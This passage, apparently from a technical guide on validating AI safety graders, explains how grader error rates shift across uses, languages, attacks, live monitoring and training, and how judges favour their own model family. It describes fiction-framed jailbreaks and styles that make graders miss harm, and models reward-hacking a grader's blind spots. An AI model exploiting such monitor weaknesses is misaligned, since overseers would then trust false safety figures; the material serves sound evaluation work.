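A tool that fails the equivalence test is a new method for that use, and so is one that deliberately measures something else, such as a grader with a revised rubric. If the interval crosses the margin, the developer can collect more data or treat the tool as new in the meantime. A new method needs its own validation against human labels and its own series of results. The developer must also check what the threshold was based on. A limit of 1% on answers that people would call harmful still applies with the new grader.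 But an internal alarm set at 2% of answers flagged, based on experience with the old grader, would go off too late if the new grader wrongly flags fewer than half as many answers, so the company would need to choose a new level.

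## Whether a validation holds for another use

A tool can stay the same while its use changes. The developer validated the grader on English answers from one chat model, to decide whether fewer than 1% of them were harmful. A colleague might want to run the same grader, with the same instructions, on answers to a new kind of attack, on Spanish answers or on live conversations. A bridging study would find no difference because the tool is the same, but the sensitivity and specificity measured in the original validation could both be wrong for the new use.

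### Validity belongs to a use

Researchers in educational testing have a well-developed account of this problem. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, argues that people validate a proposed interpretation or use of test scores, not the test itself. They write down every claim that leads from a student's answers to the decision based on them, then check whether the evidence supports each one. An ambitious claim needs more support than a modest one. A spelling test might sort pupils into classes well and still be a poor basis for deciding which teachers to dismiss.

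Kane groups the steps of such an argument into four types of inference, which fit the developer's safety case closely:

| Inference | In the developer's safety case | A change that could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The grader's labels, once corrected, give the rate that careful readers would find | Harmful answers take a form that the grader often misses |
| Generalisation | The 10,000 requests represent the whole defined set | The claim grows to cover requests outside the set |
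| Extrapolation | The model treats the public as it treated the test | Users attack the model in ways that the test left out |
| Decision | A harm rate below 1% is low enough for release | The company offers the model to children |

Validating the grader supports only the scoring inference, and only for answers like those in the validation.

Some test theorists reject this account and hold that a test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, however the scores are used. The disagreement matters little here because, even if validity is a property of the grader, the grader may measure harm well in plain instructions and badly in fiction. The developer still has to know which kind of answer the grader will be used to score.

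Medical engineers use the term "context of use" for a similar idea. ASME V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, applies it to physics-based computer models of medical devices. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) adapts the standard's main concepts to AI models that produce evidence about drugs. A company first states the question it wants to answer, then the context of use, which is the model's specific role and scope in answering that question. Credibility means evidence-based trust in the model's performance in that context.

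The amount of evidence needed depends on what the FDA calls model risk, which combines the model's influence (its weight relative to other evidence) with the consequence of a wrong decision. In one example, a company relies on an AI model alone to decide which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. Influence and consequence are both high, so the risk is high. In another example, an AI system checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug, and staff also measure a sample from each batch. A wrong decision would be just as serious, but the sampling lowers the model's influence, so the risk is medium.

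The developer's grader has limited influence on the release decision, because people also read 3,150 of the answers. If the same grader blocked answers to the public and nobody checked its work, its influence would be high and it would need stronger evidence.

The guidance covers drugs and biological products, not AI safety cases, and it still appears to be a draft. The FDA website marked it "Not for implementation" in March 2026. In July, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain. Even so, the concept has spread to other guidance. "Clear context of use" is one of the ten principles in FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*, written with its European counterpart. A March 2026 draft applies the concept to alternatives to animal testing, and *Beyond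 Animal Testing* (National Law Review, 2026) notes the FDA's warning that a method's appearance in one past review is not general approval. Accreditation bodies take the same position on laboratory methods used outside their intended scope. A developer therefore can't justify a grader merely by pointing to a well-known benchmark that uses it.

### What has to stay the same

A grader's sensitivity is an average over harmful answers, so it carries over to a new use if the new use has the same kinds of harmful answers, in the same proportions, as the validation. Specificity carries over if the same is true of harmless answers. The grader's version, instructions and settings must also stay the same, as must the definition of harm that the human readers applied.

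Sensitivity and specificity can stay the same when the share of harmful answers changes, but the percentage of flags that are correct depends on how common harmful answers are. In the developer's test, 51 of the 150 flags were correct, or 34%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 81% of flags would be correct for a model whose answers are harmful 5% of the time.

A change in the mixture of harmful answers is enough to change sensitivity. Suppose the grader catches 90% of explicit instructions but only 50% of harmful details inside a story. If three quarters of the harmful answers are explicit, its sensitivity is:

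0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.80

Then someone discovers a set of attacks that present every request as fiction, so all the harmful answers are stories. The grader's sensitivity falls to 0.50, although it detects each kind of harmful answer as well as it did before.

The developer tests the chat model on 10,000 requests that use these attacks and wants to make the same claim of less than 1%. In fact, 150 of the answers (1.5%) are harmful, so the claim is false. The grader catches 75 of them. Its specificity is still 0.99, so it also flags 1% of the harmless answers:

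flagged rate = 0.015 × 0.50 + 0.985 × 0.01 = 1.735%

The developer corrects this figure with the old sensitivity of 0.80:

estimated rate = (0.01735 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.93%

The estimate of 0.93% is below 1%, so the false claim passes. With the true sensitivity of 0.50, the same formula gives 1.5%. A confidence interval around 0.93% would extend above 1%, which might make a reviewer hesitate. But the interval accounts only for chance, and labelling more answers from the old test would narrow it around the wrong value.

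An improvement in the grader can cause a larger error than this. The attacks might also make the model refuse more often, which would raise specificity because refusals are easy to recognise as harmless. Suppose specificity rises from 99% to 99.5% while sensitivity falls to 50%. The old correction then gives 0.31%, because it subtracts about twice as many false alarms as the grader raised.

People can find both errors by reading answers from the new test. In the example with unchanged specificity, a random sample of 3,000 unflagged answers would contain about 23 harmful ones. It would contain about six if sensitivity were still 0.80 and the true rate of harmful answers were 0.93%. The grader must not help choose the harmful answers for this check. If the developer took them from answers the grader had flagged, measured sensitivity would be 100% however many harmful answers the grader had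 missed.

### How far error rates move

The fall from 80% to 50% is a made-up example, but several studies have found large changes in the accuracy of real graders. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four published safety graders on answers from four open-weight models. The models had received harmful requests either directly or through one of four attacks, such as adding a string of characters that a program had optimised to stop the models refusing. The study used 6,642 human labels.

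On 2,746 of these answers, half of them harmful, the graders did little better than guessing. Their accuracy varied with the topic and with the combination of attack and model. On direct requests, one grader correctly judged 45% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. A developer moving from an old test to a new one could easily face a change of attack, model and topic all at once.

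A different cut-off for calling an answer harmful would not have helped much. In the study, another of the graders had a 48% to 64% chance, depending on the attack, of scoring a random harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B higher than a random harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. The average of several graders' scores did not clearly match human ratings either.

The study's design makes graders look worse than they would on all of a model's answers. People labelled only the answers that StrongREJECT, an automated grader, had already flagged as harmful. StrongREJECT had therefore wrongly flagged every harmless answer in the data, and other graders were more likely to make the same mistake on these answers than on most harmless ones. The data leave out the many plain refusals that StrongREJECT correctly passed, along with any harmful answers that it missed. The results are good evidence that graders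 over-flag answers to attacks, but they provide little evidence about missed harm, which is the more dangerous error for the developer's claim.

The study also appears to swap two percentages. It describes 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the data and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but the counts give the reverse. The counts are probably right, since the study also reports fewer answers at higher human harm ratings. If so, nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags were false alarms.

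*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) provides the better evidence on missed harm. It found that small changes, such as to the style of a model's output, could raise a safety grader's false negative rate (the share of harmful answers it misses) by up to 0.24 on the same dataset. A rise that large would lower the sensitivity of the developer's grader from 80% to 56%, close to the invented figure. This was the largest rise reported, so most changes of style presumably have less effect. When Eiras and colleagues deliberately altered outputs to deceive the graders, some graders passed every harmful output.

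A grader's agreement with human scores can depend as much on the setting of a conversation as on its style. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared human scores with those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 242 customer-service conversations. On a measure called irreversible action safety, the average human score was 4.0 to 6.1 times the grader's in telecom conversations, but only 1.2 to 1.8 times in retail ones.

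A company that used the gap between human and GPT-5 scores in telecom to correct GPT-5's scores in retail would get results that are far too high. In the simplest configuration, human scores in telecom were 6.07 times those of GPT-5. Multiplying GPT-5's retail average of about 0.38 by 6.07 gives 2.3, while the human average in retail was 0.67. No annotator's average in telecom was above 1.

The ratios use the scores of only one of three annotators, but the other two gave similarly high safety scores in telecom, so the large gap there does not come from one unusual annotator. The ratios compare averages, so they don't show how often people and graders agreed on individual conversations. Singh and colleagues also work at Sprinklr, a software vendor.

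### When the definition of harm changes

A new use may also need a new definition of harm. Suppose a school wants a version of the chat model that never discusses alcohol. The developer can add this rule to the grader's instructions in a minute, but the grader may not follow it.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 graders with altered definitions of safety. One definition counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. A stricter one counted every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a question about where to find help. The graders should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts on 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, but they changed about 5%. Their accuracy fell by up to 0.15.

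The graders were about as accurate with no definition as with the original one, which resembled those of the large AI companies. A grader can therefore agree well with human labels without using the rubric, because it learned a similar idea of harm in training. That agreement would disappear if the developer changed the rubric.

The graders could follow unfamiliar rules when these did not conflict with what they had learned. Most had no trouble with a rule that only ball sports were unsafe, although Claude models and a few others made many mistakes on prompts that were harmful by ordinary standards. When Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with classes 1 and 2 and removed all mention of safety, the graders responded to the altered definitions more than twice as strongly, but still changed fewer verdicts than they should have.

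Neutral labels may therefore help the developer's grader apply the school's rule, but the developer would have to validate the new instructions. Alloula and colleagues caution that a more adaptable grader is also easier to mislead with false information. They mainly tested users' requests, but report a consistent pattern for models' answers. The developer can run a quick check by removing the rubric, or reversing one of its rules, and counting how many labels change. If hardly any change, the grader is not following the rubric.

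A grader's verdict can also change when a policy is reworded but its meaning stays the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes an agent that republished material from a public health website. A grader rated this safe under a policy written in the passive voice, but rated the same actions unsafe under a version that substituted synonyms and under one that put an exception first. One case can't show how common this is, but it suggests that the developer should rerun the grader on the labelled answers after any edit to the rubric, even one that only tidies the language.

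### From a research comparison to a release decision

Researchers often use a grader to find out which of two models is safer. If the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on both, its false alarms largely cancel out:

difference in flagged rates = difference in true rates × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader has 80% sensitivity and flags 1.5% of answers from draft A and 2.3% from draft B. Draft B's true rate is about one percentage point higher than draft A's whether specificity is 98.5% or 99.5%, so the researcher can choose draft A without knowing specificity precisely. The person deciding on release does need to know the specificity, because it determines whether draft A meets the 1% threshold.

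The harness checks, the rubric and the rough error rates from the comparison are useful for the release decision. The rough rates help the developer decide how many answers people should label. The developer then needs precise error rates for the final model, measured on its answers to the requests in the claim. Fiedler's comparison of two models on biology questions shows the danger of using another model's error rates instead.

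The comparison also needs evidence that the grader's error rates are the same for both drafts, since a grader that misses harmful details in long stories would favour a draft whose harmful details appear in long stories.

### From capability to propensity

A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous when it tries, and a propensity test measures how often it does so in ordinary use. A grader that recognises a working attack on a web server could be useful in both, but the tests count different things, because a failed attack is evidence of limited capability but also shows that the model was willing to attack.

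The human labels have to reflect whether the claim is about propensity or capability. The annotators in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted malicious code as harmful even if it would not run, because they were judging whether the model had complied with the request. Those labels suit a claim about propensity but would exaggerate capability. Labels that counted only working code as harmful would understate propensity, because they would leave out failed attempts.

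Specificity also matters far more in the propensity test, where the behaviour is usually rarer. If a model succeeds in 40% of capability tasks, a grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity marks 39% of them as successes. If the model misbehaves in 0.5% of ordinary conversations, a grader with the same error rates flags 5.4% of them.

When a developer turns a capability test into a propensity test, the sandbox, the logs and the grader's subject knowledge carry over. But people need to label ordinary conversations, including failed and abandoned attempts, and the developer needs a large sample of harmless conversations to estimate specificity. The prompts must also change to resemble normal use, because a capability test usually pushes the model to do its best at the dangerous task.

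### From one language to another

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala et al., 2026) had six graders judge the same answers in English and in French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi translations. On 300 answers about matters such as finance and hiring, the grader Command-A gave the same safety verdict across languages 98.7% of the time. But its Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does, was only 0.09.

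Together, these figures imply that Command-A gave its rarer verdict, presumably "unsafe", to fewer than 1% of the answers. An answer that got this verdict in one language had about a one in ten chance of getting it in another. A grader like this would report similar harm rates in English and Hindi while flagging almost entirely different answers.

The graders were more consistent on answers about violence, crime and self-harm, with alphas from 0.37 to 0.80. Alpha was also low when advice answers were reworded within English. Vishnubhotla and colleagues produced ten paraphrases of each answer, and GPT-4o-mini's safety verdicts matched 98.9% of the time but had an alpha of only 0.13.

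The study has no human reference labels, so it can't show which verdict was right when two differed. One model wrote all the answers, and machine translation may have changed the meaning of some. The published figures for agreement between graders on the advice answers are identical for French and Farsi on all six criteria, which looks like a copying mistake. Still, the low alphas are a good reason not to assume that a grader's sensitivity in English holds in Spanish.

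The analysis code and most of the harness checks carry over to Spanish without change. The developer should check the length limit again, because models split words into tokens differently in different languages and a fixed limit may cut some answers off earlier. The rubric carries over only if the definition of harm is the same. Alloula and colleagues note, for example, that a request about alcohol counts as unsafe in many Arabic-speaking countries.

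Fluent speakers then need to label both flagged and unflagged answers that the model wrote in Spanish. Translated English answers are a poor substitute, since they may lack the slang and local references that make harm hard to spot. The developer could instead translate the Spanish answers into English for the old grader, but then the translation software would need its own validation. If the test contains only 300 Spanish answers, having people read them all would take less work than validating a grader.

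### From an offline test to a live monitor

A developer may want to reuse the grader after release to block harmful answers or alert staff. If users' requests resemble those in the test, the error rates should hold at first. But what they mean in practice depends on the volume of traffic. Suppose the chat model gives a million answers a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, the grader would catch 80 of the 100 harmful answers each day and raise almost 10,000 false alarms. Staff would have to read about 125 flagged answers to find each harmful one.

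The monitor may also have less text to judge than the grader did. An offline grader reads the finished answer, but a monitor that blocks harm in time may have to decide after a few sentences, so the developer has to measure its errors on unfinished answers. If the developer uses a smaller model to save time, that model is a new grader and needs its own validation.

Users can try again when the monitor blocks them. If each harmful answer has an independent 20% chance of getting past the monitor, a user who gets the model to produce five has a 67% chance of receiving at least one. The developer should therefore measure how often a persistent user succeeds, as well as the share of individual harmful answers that the monitor catches.

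Traffic also changes over time. The FDA calls this data drift and recommends maintaining the evidence for a model throughout its use. Alloula and colleagues studied one cause of drift with 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024. Explaining the unfamiliar terms to the graders raised their average F1 score by 0.06, although one grader did slightly worse. A list of new terms could therefore help a monitor, provided the developer tests its effect.

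If users find a style that the monitor misses, flags may fall while harm increases. People therefore still need to regularly read a random sample of unflagged conversations, as far as privacy rules allow.

### From measurement to training reward

Developers can also use a grader to train the model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, the grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If answers that the grader calls harmless get a high reward, the model can increase its reward by giving fewer harmful answers or by giving harmful answers of a kind that the grader misses. Exploiting the grader's errors in this way is a form of reward hacking, and it can happen without the model intending to deceive.

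The two kinds of harmful answer in the earlier example show how this would distort a measurement. Before training, the chat model gives 64 harmful answers in 10,000, 48 of them explicit and 16 inside stories. The grader catches about 51 of them, and the corrected rate is 0.64%. Suppose training reduces the explicit ones to 5 but raises the number in stories to 60. The model now gives 65 harmful answers, but the grader catches only about 34. With the old error rates, the corrected rate falls to 0.43%, although the model is no safer.

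Training could also teach the model to avoid phrases that set off false alarms. If specificity rose to 99.5% as well, the old correction would give a negative rate.

Best-of-N, one of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, gives some idea of what happens when a search depends on a grader. It sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the answer the grader rates most harmful. Even if the grader has a specificity of 99%, a batch of 100 harmless answers has a 63% chance of containing at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. A single flagged answer from this attack was therefore weak evidence that the attack had worked.

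Another attack, GCG-REINFORCE, uses a grader's scores to improve its prompts step by step. Across the attacks in the study, human ratings of harm did not consistently rise as the search went on. On Llama-3.1-8B, one grader scored 48% at sorting the outputs of GCG-REINFORCE, which is worse than chance, and 64% for a version of the attack that does not use a grader's scores.

These experiments changed the prompts but not the models. They also searched for answers that a grader would flag, whereas safety training rewards answers that it would pass. The attacks by Eiras and colleagues did seek answers that graders would pass, and they completely defeated some graders, but they were deliberate. The results make it plausible that training would exploit a grader's blind spots, but they don't show how often or how badly this happens in practice.

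A grader's error rates from before training should not be assumed to hold for the trained model. The rubric and the human labelling procedure can still be used, since the model has not been optimised directly against them. After training, people need to label a fresh random sample of the model's answers, including enough that the grader did not flag to detect a fall in its sensitivity.

The developer should also keep a second grader out of training and use it only for measurement. This gives partial protection, because graders often fail on the same answers. In the published results of *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when every other grader was wrong about an answer in a difficult subset of the data, the remaining grader was right only 17% to 30% of the time, compared with more than half the time on the full set.

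A grader can lose its independence even if nobody uses it as a reward. If the developer trains 20 drafts of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags, the choice favours drafts whose harmful answers the grader misses. Rewriting the model's instructions until the flags disappear has a similar effect. The developer can prevent this by using one grader to choose among drafts and saving another, along with the human readers, for the final model.

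## Graders and code that come from the models under assessment

Keeping a second grader out of training gives little protection if that grader is closely related to the chat model. Suppose the chat model has learned from bad sources that two household cleaners are safe to mix, and it tells a user this. A grader built on the same model has probably learned the same thing and will label the answer harmless. The same problem arises if the chat model writes the analysis code and then reviews it, because the review may repeat the misunderstanding that caused a bug.

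The damage depends on how often the errors coincide. Suppose a model and its grader each err on 5% of items. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of items, or 25 in 10,000. If they share all their errors, both are wrong on 5%, or 500 in 10,000, and the grader catches none of the model's mistakes. For cases in between, with an error rate *p* for both and a correlation φ between their errors:

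both wrong = *p*² + φ × *p* × (1 − *p*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language-model judges. In this example, that correlation would produce shared errors on 2.1% of items, more than eight times as many as if the errors were independent.

If people label a random sample of the chat model's own answers, shared errors lower the measured sensitivity, and the developer can correct for them. The risk is greater when sensitivity is measured on another model's answers, or when a language model, rather than people, does the labelling.

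### Self-preference and family bias

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to favour its own model's answers, and family bias is the same tendency towards other models from the same developer. Both are easy to confuse with good judgement, because a grader that ranks its own answer first may be right. *Beyond the Surface*, a 2025 paper on measuring self-preference, separates the two by comparing a grader's scores for its own answers with trusted reference judgements. Another solution is to have different graders score the same answer.

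Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, took the second approach with eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Every model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. The measure of self-preference was:

rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

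On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places closer to first than the other judges did. All eight judges had a positive bias. These four show how much the result depends on the measure:

| Judge | Share of competitors ranked below its own answer | Rank bias | Score bias (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | +2.94 places | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | +2.22 places | −0.75 |
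| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | +0.97 places | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | +0.73 places | +0.64 |

Opus 5 nearly always preferred its own answers, but the whole panel also ranked them highest. Qwen's model seldom put its own answers near the top, yet still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

The bias appeared even though the models' names were hidden, so hiding them does not remove it. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names for 200 questions, the bias fell by 0.09 places. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference.

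A safety claim with a threshold depends on absolute labels, so the score bias is more relevant to the developer than the rank bias, but it is also harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers three quarters of a point lower than the other judges scored them, perhaps because it is strict with every model's answers. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so the results can't yet show which judges were right.

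*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much judges favour answers from their own model family, excluding answers the judge itself wrote. The study collected 9,312 judgements from four older open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. An answer's chance of winning a comparison was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher with a judge from its own family than with the other judges. Simply comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for others put Qwen's bias at 16 points and Yi's at about zero, because that calculation did not adjust for Qwen's answers being the strongest and Yi's the weakest. Comparing different judges on the same answers gave both families a bias of 7.6 points.

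Familiarity may explain part of the bias. Judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the statistical effect of family by 61%. Awuni and colleagues caution that this does not prove familiarity causes the bias. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, likewise found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. However, *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones.

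The developer's grader gives each answer one of two labels, which is different from ranking or comparing answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They asked 12 judges whether answers met criteria that a program could also check, such as containing no commas or passing a software test. They then counted how often a judge passed an answer that did not meet a criterion.

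On the programming tasks, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own code as with code from unrelated models. It was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so this ratio is a comparison of rare errors. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8, and one large Qwen model had no significant bias. On the simpler writing instructions, most ratios were slightly above 1, and only two were statistically significant.

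A direct test on safety found a similar effect. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used judges from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families. Judges were modestly less likely to call their own family's answers unacceptable, after accounting for how strict each judge was and how often each model gave unacceptable answers.

Even a moderate bias could let a false claim pass, as the attacks that used fiction did. Suppose the grader misses 20% of harmful answers from unrelated models but 30% of those from the chat model, which is related to it. If 1.1% of the chat model's answers are harmful, correcting for the 20% miss rate gives an estimate of 0.96%.

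### Shared errors across developers

Choosing a grader from another developer removes family bias but leaves many shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was larger between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them, so an outside grader may become less independent as models improve.

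The overlap can be even larger in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but a vote could not identify which one.

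Kohli converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. For *k* judges with an average correlation of φ between their errors:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

A panel of nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 between them was worth 2.18 independent votes. The judges came from seven families and classified 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had each labelled. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Some items were ambiguous, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

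The average correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same developer and 0.39 between judges from different ones. This is compatible with the evidence of family bias, because a judge can be lenient towards the style of models from its own family and also make mistakes that most other models make. The household cleaners are an example of these shared mistakes. If the false information is common on the internet, a grader from any developer may have learned it.

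### Correcting family bias with multicalibration

Human labels can also help to correct a biased judge. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes CaLLM, a method for judges that compare two answers and give a probability that a person would prefer the first. A judge is calibrated if, for example, people prefer the first answer in 70% of the cases where the judge gives a probability of 70%. Multicalibration requires this to hold within each of many groups of cases, including the group where only one answer comes from the judge's model family.

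If the judge reports 70% confidence in a related model's answer in each of 1,000 comparisons, but people prefer that answer in only 600, CaLLM would lower the confidence in similar cases to about 60%. It does this without retraining the judge. A separate program takes the judge's confidence, a numerical summary of the two answers and a set of human preferences, then searches for groups of comparisons where the confidence is consistently too high or too low. Nobody has to name the groups in advance, although doing so helps.

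The experiments used Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta, as the judge on five datasets. CaLLM reduced the error linked to model family by a median of 46%, compared with at most 31% for other methods. The judge's accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. Results were better with more data, with a remaining family error of 2.6% on a dataset of 53,800 comparisons and 11.9% on one with 709.

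CaLLM would be hard to use for the developer's claim. It works on comparisons, while the claim requires a label for each answer. One of the five datasets contained safety-related prompts, but the experiment counted the more helpful answer as correct, so it did not test harm detection. The mathematical guarantee is also weaker for rare groups. Other things being equal, the limit on the error is about ten times looser for a group one hundredth as common. Harmful answers from the chat model are rare, and the human labels needed to correct the grader's errors on them would also support a direct estimate.

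### Evaluation code written by AI

Models now write much of the software at the companies that build them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure is self-reported and covers all of Anthropic's code, so it does not show how much of the evaluation software Claude wrote. But evaluation code is unlikely to be an exception. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, helped Gringras build the software that tested it.

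Public statements about reviewing such code can be very brief. CaLLM states that its researchers used AI tools to help with their experiment code and reviewed everything the tools produced. That disclosure is useful in a research paper, but a safety case should also identify the model that wrote the code, the people who read it and the tests it passed. Who wrote the tests also matters, because if the same model wrote the program and the tests, both may follow the same misreading of the specification.

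Engineers have long hoped to avoid such mistakes by having several teams write the same program independently. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson gave one specification to 27 programmers and found that their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents built on models from several companies (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They took 48 programs that had passed an initial screening and ran them on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with the roughly 115 expected if failures were independent.

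Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Using several programs still reduced failures. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, compared with 131 for a majority vote of three, and 68% of the possible trios had no failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that variety in the code does not show whether two programs fail independently.

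Suppose the developer's specification says to "treat a missing label as a failure". The developer means that an unlabelled answer should count as harmful, but two coding agents both take it to mean that the run failed, and they drop the answer from the count. Their programs give identical results, which are wrong in the direction that favours the safety claim.

### A company's models rating their own contribution

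A model can also end up rating its own work, as in Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The company says it used its own models to make the ratings.

The true share is lower than 26% if the rating model is too generous to Claude, and higher if it misses contributions that people would notice. Missing contributions would be the more dangerous error in a safety case based on the claim that AI does little of its own development. The studies of self-preference don't show which error is more likely, because they tested judgements of answers rather than of who led a project. Anthropic could find out by having people rate a random sample of the same work from both months without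 seeing the model's ratings.

### Choosing an independent check

A grader from another model family is a sensible default, but it may be weaker than the one it replaces. Pombal and colleagues found that a committee of judges from five families reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and that including good judges mattered more than including different families. Suppose a grader from the chat model's own family catches 70% of the chat model's harmful answers, after allowing for family bias, and a grader from another family catches 55%. If the developer can use only one and their false alarm rates are similar, the grader from the same family is the better choice.

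Using both graders may be better. If their misses are independent, 30% × 45% = 13.5% of harmful answers escape both. If the outside grader catches nothing that the related grader missed, 30% still escape. The developer can measure how much the misses overlap on answers that people have labelled. People should then read every answer that either grader flags, because a majority vote would discard correct flags from a single grader. They also need to read a sample of the answers that both graders passed.

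Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that, when a grader is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting for the grader's errors can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. A claim that would need 3,000 human labels without a grader would still need at least 1,500 with such a grader. The labellers should work without AI suggestions, which may introduce the grader's errors into their labels.

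For code, a person rather than another model should write the independent second program. Somebody else should still review the specification, since the 1986 experiment suggests that people can also misread one in the same way as each other. A person should also choose any planted errors, because a model may choose the kinds it can already find.

The developer's main estimate needs no AI-written code at all, because anyone with a calculator can work out the 0.64% from the human labels.

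## Putting the evidence about tools into the safety case

The developer now has thousands of human labels, a record of checks on the harness and a set of tests of the analysis code. This evidence about the tools supports the claim of fewer than 1% harmful answers only by giving reasons to believe the figure of 0.64%. A reviewer who receives it unsorted will struggle to see which document supports which step, or to notice a step without support.

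### A separate argument for confidence

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposed splitting a safety case into two linked arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and its hazards. The confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument, including reasons for trusting the tests. When authors mix the two, they tend to include anything that might bear on safety, so the document becomes long and its weak steps are easy to overlook.

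The paper lists ways software testing can mislead. The test oracle (whatever decides whether a test has passed) may be faulty, testers may unknowingly test a different version of the system, and results may be corrupted between collection and analysis. In the developer's project, these would be faults in the grader, the harness and the analysis code.

The two arguments connect at "assurance claim points". An author marks one wherever the safety argument relies on an inference, context or evidence. The step from a harm rate below 1% to "safe enough to release" is an inference, the written definition of the requests is context, and the 0.64% figure is evidence. Nearly all the work on tools supports using that figure as evidence.

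At each point, the author gives grounds for the assertion, identifies gaps in knowledge about it (assurance deficits), and explains why the remaining gaps are acceptable. The author argues separately that each item of evidence is trustworthy, meaning free from flaws, and that it is appropriate to the claim. Hawkins and colleagues consider trustworthiness generally easier to show than appropriateness. A log can prove that the right version of the grader labelled all 10,000 answers, but the developer needed 3,150 human labels to find out how well the grader's labels correspond to harm.

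An author can accept a deficit because contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, or because the rest of the argument would hardly change if it did. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a word processor that might have corrupted the design document for an insulin pump. They argue that nobody has reported such a fault in the word processor, and that tests of the finished pump would expose an error in the document anyway. The developer could dismiss doubts about the plotting script in the same way. Neither argument works for the grader, because researchers have found many faulty graders and whether the claim holds depends on how many harmful answers this one missed.

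The paper gives four remedies for a deficit that matters: changing the system's design, restricting how people use it, adding independent evidence to the safety argument, or strengthening the confidence argument. The effort should match the risk, because the writer of a safety case could go on collecting evidence forever. The paper also advises checking whether separate lines of evidence share a weakness. If a safety case cites an offline test and a live monitor that both use the same grader, the second adds much less than it seems to.

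The only evidence Hawkins and colleagues had that the separation helps was an example of a hypothetical pump and some preliminary experience. Trying it takes little work, though, since it mostly reorganises material that a careful developer already has.

### Searching for defeaters

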